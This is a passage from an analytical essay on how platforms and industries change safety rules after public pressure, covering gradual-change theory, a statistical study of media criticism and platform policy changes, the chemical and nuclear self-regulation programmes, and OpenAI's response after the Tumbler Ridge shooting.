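Internal messages and executives' own accounts are the best evidence of whether firms imitated each other. Zuckerberg's remark to Osnos is especially credible because it weakens Facebook's official explanation. Because of it, imitation is well supported at Facebook in August 2018 and plausible at YouTube and Spotify. A common shock better explains the changes in June 2020 and January 2021, though imitation may have influenced their exact dates.

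Even the evidence from 2018 concerns the removal of one person's accounts, which an executive can order overnight. A new rule takes longer to write, and Reddit had promised the most substantial one in these waves weeks earlier. Famous waves are also a biased sample. A broader archive of platforms' written rules gives less support to the idea that firms imitate each other, because changes by rivals predict fewer changes at a firm.

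## The view that change is mostly gradual, and what the archive of platform rules shows

Friction, shocks, penalties and imitation are all meant to explain why rules stay the same for years and then change suddenly. Other scholars argue that institutions instead change constantly in small steps, and that the public notices only the last one. Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial fits this view fairly well, because the company had already made several partial concessions.

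### Layers, neglect and reinterpretation

The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen (2012), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, develop an approach that Thelen had worked out earlier with the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck. They distinguish four ways in which institutions change:

- Layering adds new rules on top of old ones or beside them.
- Drift happens when people leave a rule alone while the world around it changes, so that the same words come to have a different effect.
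- Conversion puts an existing rule to a new use by reinterpreting it.
- Displacement removes the old rule and puts a new one in its place, sometimes quickly and sometimes over many years.

Which of these to expect depends on whether defenders of the old rule can block a formal change and how much discretion the rule gives the people who interpret and enforce it.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
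|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block a change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders can't block a change** | Displacement | Conversion |

Platforms offer examples of most of these. Facebook layered a limit on distribution over its existing rules on hatred. Twitter converted a rule in October 2020, when it began to read its written policy more broadly and remove Holocaust denial under it. Drift is the least visible of the four and matters most for delay. Facebook grew from about 200 million users in the spring of 2009 to 2.7 billion a decade later. Its rule on Holocaust denial stayed much the same, but leaving up a post that denied the Holocaust had far greater consequences by the end of that period.

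Capoccia, a political scientist who studies institutions, describes theories of gradual change from within as highly influential in his field. Their weakness is that almost any history looks gradual if you count small enough steps. Mahoney and Thelen's edited volume has a chapter on the development of US Social Security, the same programme that Jones and colleagues use to illustrate a burst. A gradualist can treat the minor adjustments of 1943 and 1946 as layers, while a friction theorist can treat them as signs of how little Congress managed to do. Settling the disagreement depends partly on measuring how much of the total change came in the burst.

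### Eighty years of small changes in American insurance

Schneiberg's (2005) history of American property insurance, in *Combining New Institutionalisms*, shows how small changes can keep a system going for decades and then bring it down. Until about 1950, companies fixed prices together through more than 1,000 associations. They sold their policies through independent agents, each of whom represented four to twelve companies.

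Because the associations stopped companies from competing on price, the companies competed for agents by paying them higher commissions, and they passed the expense on to customers. Commissions rose from about 5% of premiums in the 1850s to more than 20% by 1900 and 30% by the 1930s. Twenty-three states passed laws against price-fixing agreements between the 1880s and the 1920s, and nine held legislative investigations between 1909 and 1915. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurance.

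Over eighty years, each of these attacks led to a repair that kept joint pricing in place, a pattern Mahoney and Thelen would call layering. Companies agreed to cap commissions, then broke the caps. Thirty-three states passed laws between 1909 and 1928 that let the associations go on setting prices under public supervision. Within a year of the Supreme Court's ruling, Congress exempted the industry from most federal antitrust law, and nearly every state then passed a law authorising and regulating the associations.

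The end came quickly, but the rule changes behind it were modest. California allowed price competition in 1947, and in the 1950s New York and several other states let some insurers charge less than the associations' rates. Officials meant only to improve the old system. But the changes allowed companies such as State Farm and Allstate, which dealt with customers directly and paid commissions as low as 10%, to undercut the associations. If $30 of a $100 premium went to the agent and $70 to everything else, a company paying 10% could charge about $78 for the same policy. Members of the associations could not match such prices without breaking their own agreements. The direct sellers took nearly half the home insurance market and over 60% of the private car insurance market, and the associations conceded defeat in 1960.

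Schneiberg writes that this history evokes punctuated equilibrium, so it only partly supports the gradualist view. It also has much in common with Kingdon's account, because scandals changed little until the Justice Department and others could offer a rival model of insurance as an ordinary competitive business. The history does fit the gradualist view in that the pressure came from inside the system and the decisive legal steps were small. Schneiberg chose the case because it was a puzzle for existing theories, and he used it to build a theory rather than test one.

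### Changes that nobody announces

If most changes at technology firms go unreported, the impression that firms change rarely and suddenly could come from the reporting. Barrett and Kreiss (2019), in *Platform transience*, give some reason to think it does. Between January and May 2019, they were studying the tools Facebook offered to political advertisers. They had built campaigns in its system without running them, and some targeted Americans whom Facebook classed on a five-step scale from "very conservative" to "very liberal".

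On 14 March they learned from a notice in the advertising system that Facebook was removing all five categories. They found no announcement on the company's blog, no major news coverage, and no Facebook document showing that the categories had ever existed. They think they would have missed the change without their saved campaigns. Almost nobody saw Facebook make the change, though it was arguably a safeguard because it limited how precisely campaigns could target voters by ideology.

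Their other case is a button that let users tell their friends they had voted. Facebook introduced it in 2008, and researchers estimated from an experiment during the 2010 American elections that election reminders had brought 340,000 more people to the polls. Journalists then asked who saw the button and whether it could favour one side. Facebook said in 2014 that it had stopped officially testing the button, at least in the United States, and in 2016 it moved the option behind several menus. Barrett and Kreiss collected screenshots from nine countries and found that the button's design, wording and position varied from one election to the next, mostly without explanation.

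They call this pattern platform transience, meaning fast and continual change in a platform's policies, procedures and features. They suspect that pressure from journalists and the wish to sell more advertising drove much of it, but acknowledge that they cannot know. They chose both cases partly because the press had covered them, so these are not the most obscure changes. The gradualist view also requires small steps to add up to a larger change, and frequent changes, such as altering a button every few months, may not do so.

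### More than 300 changes in eighteen months

The largest count of announced changes comes from Decode Democracy, a campaign group that grew out of MapLight, an American organisation that tracks money in politics. The group's *All Change, No Fix* (2021) found at least 321 policy changes at nine platforms between 1 August 2019 and 22 January 2021, or one every 1.7 days. Facebook made 110 of them, Twitter 65 and Google 51.

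| Subject | Changes |
|---|---|
| Elections and civic integrity | 123 |
| Public health | 53 |
| Violence and extremism | 43 |
| Privacy and data | 41 |
| Consumer empowerment | 31 |
| Governance and operations | 30 |

These figures make it hard to argue that platforms rarely change their rules, but they don't show that the changes were gradual. The eighteen months included a pandemic, the protests over George Floyd's death and a presidential election, so the whole period may have been one long burst of changes. The pace also varied within the period. Of Facebook's 33 changes on elections, 27 came after the first presidential caucuses on 3 February 2020, compared with about 22 if the pace had been even.

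Decode Democracy argues that the platforms nearly always reacted to crises instead of preparing for them. Its best example is Facebook's policy against false claims about the coronavirus vaccines. The American effort to develop a vaccine began in the spring of 2020, when opposition to vaccination was already widespread online, but Facebook adopted the policy only on 3 December, less than two weeks before the first doses. The group was campaigning for new laws and chose its examples to show that self-regulation had failed.

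A count of this kind also gives every change equal weight, even when one reverses another. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for hand sanitiser, disinfecting wipes and testing kits, and in August it repealed the ban. That counts as two changes, although the net change in its rules on these advertisements was zero.

### Bad press and 252 rule changes

*How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance* (Marchal, Hoes and colleagues, 2024) is the main statistical study of why platforms change their rules. Katzenbach, one of those colleagues, told fellow researchers in *New Article about 17Y of Platform Governance Changes and Media Reporting* (2024) that he believed it was the first large-scale attempt to measure how criticism affects platform rules.

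The data on rules came from the Platform Governance Archive, a collection of dated copies of platforms' public policy documents. The researchers used the versions from early 2007 to early 2021 of Facebook's and Twitter's terms of service, community guidelines and privacy policies, and of YouTube's terms and privacy policy. Excluding cosmetic edits, they found 252 changes, of which 126 were at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube.

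To measure press coverage, the researchers searched 26 American and British news outlets, removed articles that mentioned a platform only in passing, and kept those that named one in the headline, which left 19,560 articles. A language model classified 34% of them as critical of the platform, most often Facebook. The model scored 0.72 on the usual measure of accuracy for critical articles, where 1 is perfect. Random mistakes of that kind usually weaken an association rather than create one.

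They then used survival analysis, a set of methods medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Here the event is a rule change, which can happen repeatedly, so the clock restarts after each one. The researchers assumed that a single critical article does little but that criticism builds up, so they added up the negative coverage since the platform's last change. They reset the total to zero at each change, on the theory that a change relieves the pressure on the company. They also allowed a week for the company to respond.

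The model estimates the hazard, which is the rate at which changes occur at a given moment, provided that none has occurred since the last one. In simplified form, it is:

h = h₀ × 1.06^N × 0.87^R × 0.68^C × other controls

Here h₀ is the basic rate, which depends on the time since the last change, N is the accumulated negative coverage, and R is the accumulated coverage of regulatory action against the platform. C is 1 if a rival has changed its rules in the same interval and 0 otherwise. The three numbers are hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.06 means one more unit of negative coverage raises the rate of change by 6%, and a ratio below 1 means the rate falls.

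Facebook's record gives an idea of what this means in practice. Its 126 changes in about 14 years come to one every 5.8 weeks, or 0.17 a week. If that is the starting rate and everything else stays the same, the ratios imply the following:

| Situation | Changes per week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.17 | 5.8 weeks |
| One more unit of negative coverage | 0.18 | 5.5 weeks |
| Ten more units of negative coverage | 0.31 | 3.2 weeks |
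| One more unit of regulatory coverage | 0.15 | 6.7 weeks |
| A rival has changed its rules | 0.12 | 8.5 weeks |

One unit raises the rate by only 6%, but the effect compounds, so ten units raise it by 79% (1.06^10 ≈ 1.79).

The company's quarterly profits made no significant difference to the effect. The subject of the criticism also made little difference, since negative articles about a platform's own policies had a ratio of 1.05, no stronger than negative articles in general. Marchal and colleagues conclude that platforms respond to attacks on their legitimacy generally. But the study did not check whether the policy change addressed the criticism, so a new paragraph in the privacy policy would count as a response to a series of articles about extremism.

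### Why the hazard ratios are hard to interpret

The results on regulation and rivals are the opposite of what two of the earlier explanations predict. If firms weigh penalties, the threat of regulation should bring changes forward, and if they copy one another, a rival's change should too. But neither result is strong evidence against those explanations.

The model's four measures of press coverage (negative, non-negative, total and regulatory) overlap, so a single article can count toward several of them. Negative coverage has a ratio of 1.06, but each negative article also adds to total coverage, which has a ratio of 0.98. If the measures all use the same unit, one more negative article therefore raises the rate of change by about 4%, not 6% (1.06 × 0.98 = 1.04). If the article also mentions regulatory action, the combined ratio drops to 0.90, which taken literally means the article lowers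 the rate of change by 10%. More plausibly, the model can't cleanly separate the effects of measures that usually rise together. Coverage is also an indirect measure of regulatory pressure, because it includes fines and antitrust cases that no new content rule would have prevented.

The variable for rivals counts any change by a competitor, on any subject. An update to Twitter's privacy policy counted as pressure on Facebook to change something, so the variable cannot show whether firms copy particular safeguards. The ratio may also be partly a product of waiting times. Twitter and YouTube together made a change about every six weeks. A two-week gap between Facebook's changes would contain one of theirs about 29% of the time by chance, and a twelve-week gap about 87% of the time. If the variable describes the whole gap instead of being updated each week, long gaps will coincide with rivals'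 changes even if firms ignore each other.

The model also assumes that hazard ratios stay constant over time, but the researchers' checks showed that they don't. The effect of negative coverage was strongest in the first three months after a platform's last change and lasted until about the 32nd week. After that, the estimate turned negative and became much less certain. The 1.06 is therefore an average of an effect that starts out larger and fades.

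This fading fits poorly with the friction view, in which pressure accumulates, and better with Ananny and Gillespie's suspicion that outrage dissipates. But a company that made a change every six weeks can't have had many waits of more than 32 weeks. Most of these long waits probably came from YouTube, which averaged one change every 20 weeks, or from the early years.

In its standard form, the model compares only waits at the same place in the sequence, such as each platform's tenth. Twitter made 90 changes and YouTube 36, so Facebook's waits beyond the 90th have no comparison unless the later waits are pooled. However the researchers handled this, they had only three companies, and Facebook accounted for half the changes and most of the criticism.

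Marchal and colleagues say their study cannot establish causes. A scandal such as Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that misused Facebook users' data, can produce both critical articles and a new policy, even if no executive reads the articles. They did test the reverse, whether rule changes provoked criticism, and found no significant effect on negative coverage over the following one to four weeks.

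That result rules out one objection, but it conflicts with the model's assumption that a rule change sets the pressure back to zero. Critical articles keep coming at much the same rate after a change. If firms change their rules to quiet the press, this doesn't appear to work, at least within a month. They may instead be trying to satisfy advertisers or legislators, or to have a change to cite when reporters next ask questions. Or most of the 252 changes may have been too minor for the press to notice.

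### The missing measure of size

Whether change is gradual or sudden depends on the size of each change, but this study counts changes without measuring their size. Suppose two companies each revise their rules once a month for a year. One forbids a single new kind of conduct every month. The other only tidies up its wording for eleven months, then forbids twelve new kinds of conduct in the twelfth. The first company changes gradually and the second in a burst, but the survival model could not distinguish them, because both made twelve changes at regular intervals and ended the year with twelve new prohibitions.

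Decode Democracy's count has the same limitation, and the measured rate of change depends heavily on what counts as a change. The archive records an average of nine changes a year at Facebook, while Decode Democracy found 110 in eighteen months, a rate about eight times as high. Facebook was probably more active in 2020 than in earlier years, but most of the gap must arise because Decode Democracy counted announcements about features, advertising and enforcement, while the archive contains only a few written documents.

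No published study appears to have measured the size of changes across a large collection of platform rules. Schneider's comparison of Meta's hate speech policy before and after January 2025 covers a single change. Epp measured the size of changes in private firms, but he used budget data. Research on governments offers some unexpected support for the gradualist view. In *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019) studied social, environmental and morality policy and found that economic crises made policy change more incremental. Unlike a massacre or a suicide, an economic crisis lasts a long time and uses up money, so the finding may not apply to the shocks that platforms face.

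The material for a proper test exists. According to HIIG's *Platform Governance Archive v2*, the collection has grown from the rules of four platforms to 79 policies from 18 platforms, and it tracks changes daily. Researchers would need to read each change and record how many kinds of conduct it newly forbids or permits, without knowing what was in the news at the time. They could then add up the new prohibitions and new permissions separately for each month.

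*Why we should use the Gini coefficient to assess punctuated equilibrium theory* proposes a suitable measure for the next step. The Gini coefficient usually measures how unequally income is distributed among a country's people, but here it would measure how unequally policy change is distributed among months. It is 0 for the company that forbade one thing a month and 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, for the company that forbade everything in December. It is easier to interpret than kurtosis, the measure on which most of the evidence for friction rests, but it too ignores the order of events. To find out whether long quiet periods come before large changes, researchers would have to compare the real sequence with thousands of random reshufflings of the same months.

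They would also need to measure what the companies were reacting to, as *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) recommends for policy research in general. Otherwise, a platform that responded in proportion to bursts of criticism would look like one held back by friction. The news articles that Marchal and colleagues collected could provide this measure if they were sorted by subject.

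Even a good archive would miss reinterpretations that leave the published rules unchanged, such as Facebook's internal guidance on white nationalism and Twitter's decision on Holocaust denial. A study based only on published rules would therefore tend to understate the case for gradual change. To avoid this, researchers would need to add leaked guidance and public statements.

The test should also treat each subject separately, because a company can revise its rules constantly and still refuse a particular request for years. At its average rate, Facebook would have changed its main documents about a hundred times between the first request to ban Holocaust denial and the ban. For each safeguard, the gradualist view predicts a series of smaller steps spread over the whole period before the large one, while the friction view predicts a long gap. The known steps on Holocaust denial include country-by-country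 blocking in 2009 and limits on distribution by 2018, with little in between. Facebook then banned certain antisemitic stereotypes and Holocaust denial itself within a few months of each other in 2020.

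## Whether rules adopted after a crisis last and work

Platforms have dropped several of the rules they adopted in 2020, although Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial remains. Sceptics think most rules made in a crisis are symbolic. A company can quiet its critics by publishing a rule, but most of the work of enforcing it comes later, when fewer people are watching. Ananny and Gillespie's account of Uber's cap on emergency fares supports this view. Others think firms accept inspections and penalties only when a disaster has frightened them, so a crisis may be the only time to build a lasting safety institution.

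The US Navy's submarine safety programme is a good example of rules adopted after a crisis that lasted and worked. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. In 1963 the *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing 129 people. Within 54 days the Navy had set up SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the design, materials and repairs that keep a submarine watertight, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. But the Navy could order its own staff and contractors to comply, while an industry has to get competitors to agree.

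### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year the Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989, almost five years after the leak. By then the whole industry's reputation was suffering, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

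Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the harm from failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry, so each firm is tempted to leave the work to others. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, did little to prevent this. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not set required reductions in pollution. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms assessed their own progress, and the association expelled no one for falling short in the program's first decade.

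In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. Peer pressure and shared expertise might have made members improve faster than other firms. Alternatively, membership might have protected polluters from scrutiny and made them improve more slowly. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that facilities must report to the US government. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then calculated, for each facility:

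relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size and type

Firms that joined already tended to be dirtier than similar firms, and they then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference in pace stopped being significant when the researchers controlled for permanent differences between firms, but this is a weak test because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

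The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years. Comparing only the members' emissions before and after 1989 could have made Responsible Care look like a success. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

Later research on pollution is even less favourable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The programme seems to have done better on accidents, preventing an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants a year over much the same period, depending on the statistical method. This may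 be because an accident damages the firm's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

King and Lenox proposed that "informed outsiders" should check firms and impose penalties. From 2005 the programme required certification by a third party, which introduced the outside checks but not the penalties. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. Outside checks apparently achieve little by themselves, perhaps because a firm can have all the required procedures and still pollute as much as before.

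### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry moved much faster. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, and by December the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980.

INPO's main tool is peer inspection. As of 2010, a team of about twenty visited each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent staff. The rest were on loan from the industry, and the short-term visitors always came from utilities other than the one being inspected. The team spent two weeks watching how people ran and maintained the plant. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5 and showed all the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where an executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain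 why.

The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges lower premiums to plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a reactor down, backs both. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to close, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO had needed time to acquire this influence, and it grew stronger after the immediate shock had passed. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO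 in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) provides some of the best performance data, covering unplanned shutdowns at 47 nuclear plants that were already running before the Three Mile Island accident. Most such shutdowns begin with a sudden automatic stop that puts extreme stress on equipment and can turn a small fault into a larger one. The paper analyses 5,349 periods of operation and adjusts for factors including the time since each plant's last refuelling.

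| Period | Average risk of an unplanned shutdown (1976–79 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 1.00 |
| 1980–85 | 0.80 |
| 1986–91 | 0.51 |

The risk fell more in the second period than in the first, which suggests that the new practices did not fade with public attention. The decline was statistically significant at 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant got significantly worse.

These figures cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules and inspections at the same time. A before-and-after comparison would also have made Responsible Care look more effective than it was. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety also improved when utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies whose prices were not regulated. These sales came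 too late to explain the gains of the 1980s, but they may explain some of the later ones.

Unplanned shutdowns are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a disaster. Of the 47 plants, Three Mile Island's Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next to the one that melted, had the lowest estimated risk before the accident. Writing for LSE (2014), Hausman likewise cautions that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. Critics also complained that important work remained undone. According to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, 76 high-priority safety improvements had still not reached at least 62 plants seventeen years after the accident.

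### How the two programmes differed

| | Responsible Care in the United States | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Time from disaster to programme** | Almost five years | Nine months |
| **Membership** | About 130 of some 1,500 chemical firms in 1990 | Every nuclear utility |
| **Who checked** | The firm itself, until certification in 2005 | Permanent inspectors and peers from other utilities |
| **Cost of a bad result** | Mild pressure from other members | Higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives, possible referral to the NRC |

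INPO, the hastier programme, has the better record, which counts against the idea that haste makes rules symbolic. Differences between the industries also made its task easier. INPO had few members, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent heavily on safety was less likely to lose customers.

People disagree about how much INPO's success depends on the NRC. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists five reasons for its success, including the involvement of chief executives and its exclusive focus on nuclear safety. In that list, he mentions the regulator only to say that INPO is independent of it. Peach Bottom suggests that Rees is closer to the truth, since INPO had pressed the plant for more than two years without fixing its problems before the NRC closed it.

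### Platform rules on COVID-19 and the 2020 election

Platforms had no equivalent of the NRC when they wrote their emergency rules in 2020. In March, Twitter began removing posts that contradicted health authorities in potentially harmful ways, and YouTube published its COVID-19 rules in May. Both later added rules on vaccines. In September, Twitter widened its election rules to cover false claims that could undermine confidence in the result. YouTube waited until 9 December, more than a month after the vote, to ban claims that widespread fraud had changed the outcome.

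| Rule | In force | Reason given for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 election | September 2020 to March 2021 | The policy was meant for the period of an election, and the new president was in office |
| Twitter, COVID-19 | March 2020 to 23 November 2022 | None |
| YouTube, 2020 election | 9 December 2020 to 2 June 2023 | Removing the claims could curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence |
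| YouTube, COVID-19 | May 2020 to December 2024 | Its rules should adapt and leave room for public debate |

Twitter stopped acting on false claims about the 2020 election in March 2021 without announcing it, and confirmed the change only in January 2022, when CNN asked. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so the change of owner can't explain that withdrawal, though it probably explains why Twitter dropped its COVID-19 policy a month after the purchase. YouTube's owner, Alphabet, described the end of YouTube's COVID-19 rules in a September 2025 letter to a congressional committee that was investigating government pressure on platforms. The letter also promised a chance to return to people whose channels YouTube had closed under its old COVID-19 and election rules.

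Twitter's written rules were a poor guide to what it was doing. *Turning back time for Content Moderation?*, published on 28 November 2022 by HIIG, the Berlin institute behind the Platform Governance Archive, reported that none of the policies making up the Twitter Rules had changed since Musk's takeover. Twitter had stopped enforcing its COVID-19 policy five days before the report, but that policy was on a separate page outside the Twitter Rules. HIIG did note that Twitter had drastically cut its enforcement teams, and asked what rules are worth if nobody is left to enforce them.

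An emergency rule can reasonably end with the emergency. By late 2024 most people no longer faced urgent decisions about COVID-19, and platforms had less reason to treat it differently from other diseases. It is harder to argue that the election rules had served their purpose. Trump was running for president again and still repeating his claims about the 2020 election when YouTube dropped its ban.

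The rules had modest measured effects while in force. Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Twitter Flagged Donald Trump's Tweets with Election Misinformation*, found that blocking replies and shares limited a message's spread on Twitter. But those messages appeared more often on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit than messages Twitter had left alone. Messages with only a warning label spread further than unlabelled ones, though Twitter may have labelled those most likely to spread anyway. Broniatowski and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Facebook's Vaccine Misinformation Policies and Architecture During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that Facebook removed some anti-vaccine material under similar rules, but overall engagement with such material did not fall.

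Warnke, Maier and Gilbert (2024), in *Social media platforms' responses to COVID-19-related mis- and disinformation*, offer an explanation for such weak results. They argue that false stories spread because platforms make money by holding people's attention, and their algorithms promote sensational posts that do this. A platform that fully suppressed such posts would work against its own business.

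### What helps a rule survive

Four conditions seem to matter: low running costs, dedicated staff, legal backing and outside enforcement. INPO had all four to some degree and the platforms' emergency rules had almost none, so these cases can't show how much each condition contributes.

Whether a rule lasts depends partly on how its running cost compares with what the firm gets back. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had a budget of $99 million in 2010, slightly less than $1 million for each of the 104 US reactors. Better safety also saves owners money, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing. The platforms' COVID-19 rules brought in no revenue and needed constant review as medical advice changed. Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial rarely needs revision because it concerns settled history, which may have helped it survive Meta's rollback of January 2025.

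INPO, which had more than 400 staff by 1985, exists only to promote nuclear safety. No single utility can dismiss its staff, whereas Twitter employed its own enforcement teams and a new owner could remove them within weeks. But Twitter had stopped enforcing its rule on the 2020 election while those teams were still in place, so having staff isn't enough to keep a rule in force if management no longer wants it.

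A law makes a rule harder to drop quietly. Uber's lasting cap on emergency fares came from an agreement with a state attorney general, and Meta verifies advertisers in places that require it. No American law required platforms to remove false claims about vaccines or elections, and the First Amendment would have made such a law very hard to pass. After 2022, political pressure came increasingly from people who wanted platforms to drop their rules against these claims.

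The evidence is strongest for enforcement by outsiders who can impose a penalty. Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, similarly concludes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Responsible Care's certifiers could inspect a company but had no regulator like the NRC to back them.

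Even this kind of enforcement can weaken if it works well. For 2025, 90 of 95 American reactors were in the regulator's top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. In March 2026 the NRC approved cutting its inspection programme by an estimated 38%, citing the industry's strong performance as one reason. It told staff to assess the combined effects by December 2028 and then review its agreement with INPO.

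## How AI developers changed chatbot safeguards after public harm

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so campaigners have had far less time to press chatbot makers than they had with Facebook. The recorded delays run from months to a few years. Developers have mostly announced new safeguards within about two weeks of a lawsuit or news report, but often long after someone inside the company had seen the problem, as in the best-documented case, which began with a decision not to call the police.

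### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the Canadian province of British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), an automated system flagged the posts and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it because OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and the company judged that the posts did not meet that threshold. It banned the account, and Van Rootselaar opened another.

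On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and finally herself. Newsday reported that OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about her use of ChatGPT after it learned of the shooting. The public learned of the ban only on the evening of 20 February, from the Journal's article and reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

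Four federal ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said afterwards that the company had presented "no substantial new safety measures" (Bloomberg Law, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*, 2026). By the next day the ministers were threatening to legislate (Osman, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*, 2026).

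In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, promised to keep strengthening the criteria for alerting the police and to set up a direct contact for Canadian police forces. ChatGPT would also direct people in distress to local services, and OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who returned. The company had found the second account only after the police named the attacker. Sam Altman, its chief executive, met Solomon on 4 March and also promised to review cases flagged earlier and report any that met the new standard (Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026)).

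### Why the letter came when it did

The letter came sixteen days after the shooting but only six days after the disclosure. OpenAI knew about the banned account for most of the ten days before the disclosure but announced nothing. In Birkland's terms, the newspaper report was the focusing event, as the BBC's broadcast had been in the case of Molly Russell.

The events of the final three days favour the view that firms act when refusing would do them more harm. Four days after the disclosure, despite national attention, OpenAI still came to Ottawa without proposals that satisfied the ministers. It produced them within two days of the meeting, once legislation was under consideration. The proposals match what its critics were asking for, and the letter says that the police contact was "per the request of the Ministers". If OpenAI had been working through a backlog of neglected requests, it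 would have included something unrelated to the shooting, but all four commitments concerned it.

OpenAI says it had already changed the most important rule. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. She added that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to report the account it banned in June 2025. If her timing is right, the shooting cannot have caused that change, and the disclosure made public a reform that was already in place.

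The claim is hard to check. Reporters asked when the criteria had changed, and OpenAI did not answer (Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). Its spokeswoman's explanation in the Journal's report did not mention looser criteria, although mentioning them would have helped the company's case. But OpenAI had reasons to revisit the rule in the second half of 2025. Its staff had just argued over a hard case. Gizmodo also noted that when OpenAI publicly described in late August how its reviewers refer people to the police, the press was covering a murder-suicide in Connecticut linked to ChatGPT.

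The change also had little effect on OpenAI's public wording. *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, still uses the phrase "imminent and credible risk", followed by a sentence about flexibility. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, because the company largely kept the rule but reinterpreted it.

OpenAI's refusal in June 2025 may also have been carefully considered. The company told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. As an invented example, suppose reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule that catches three of the ten and wrongly reports 1% of the rest would send police to about 100 harmless people. A looser rule that catches eight and wrongly reports 5% would send them to about 500, which is about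 80 more mistaken referrals for each additional attacker identified. Any firm that loosens its criteria faces a similar tradeoff.

A call to the police might not have prevented the attack. They had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. But British Columbia claims in a lawsuit filed on 21 September 2026 that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province also alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and that management refused. No court has tested these allegations.

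### What OpenAI has carried out

Some of the promises left a public record within the year and others barely did.
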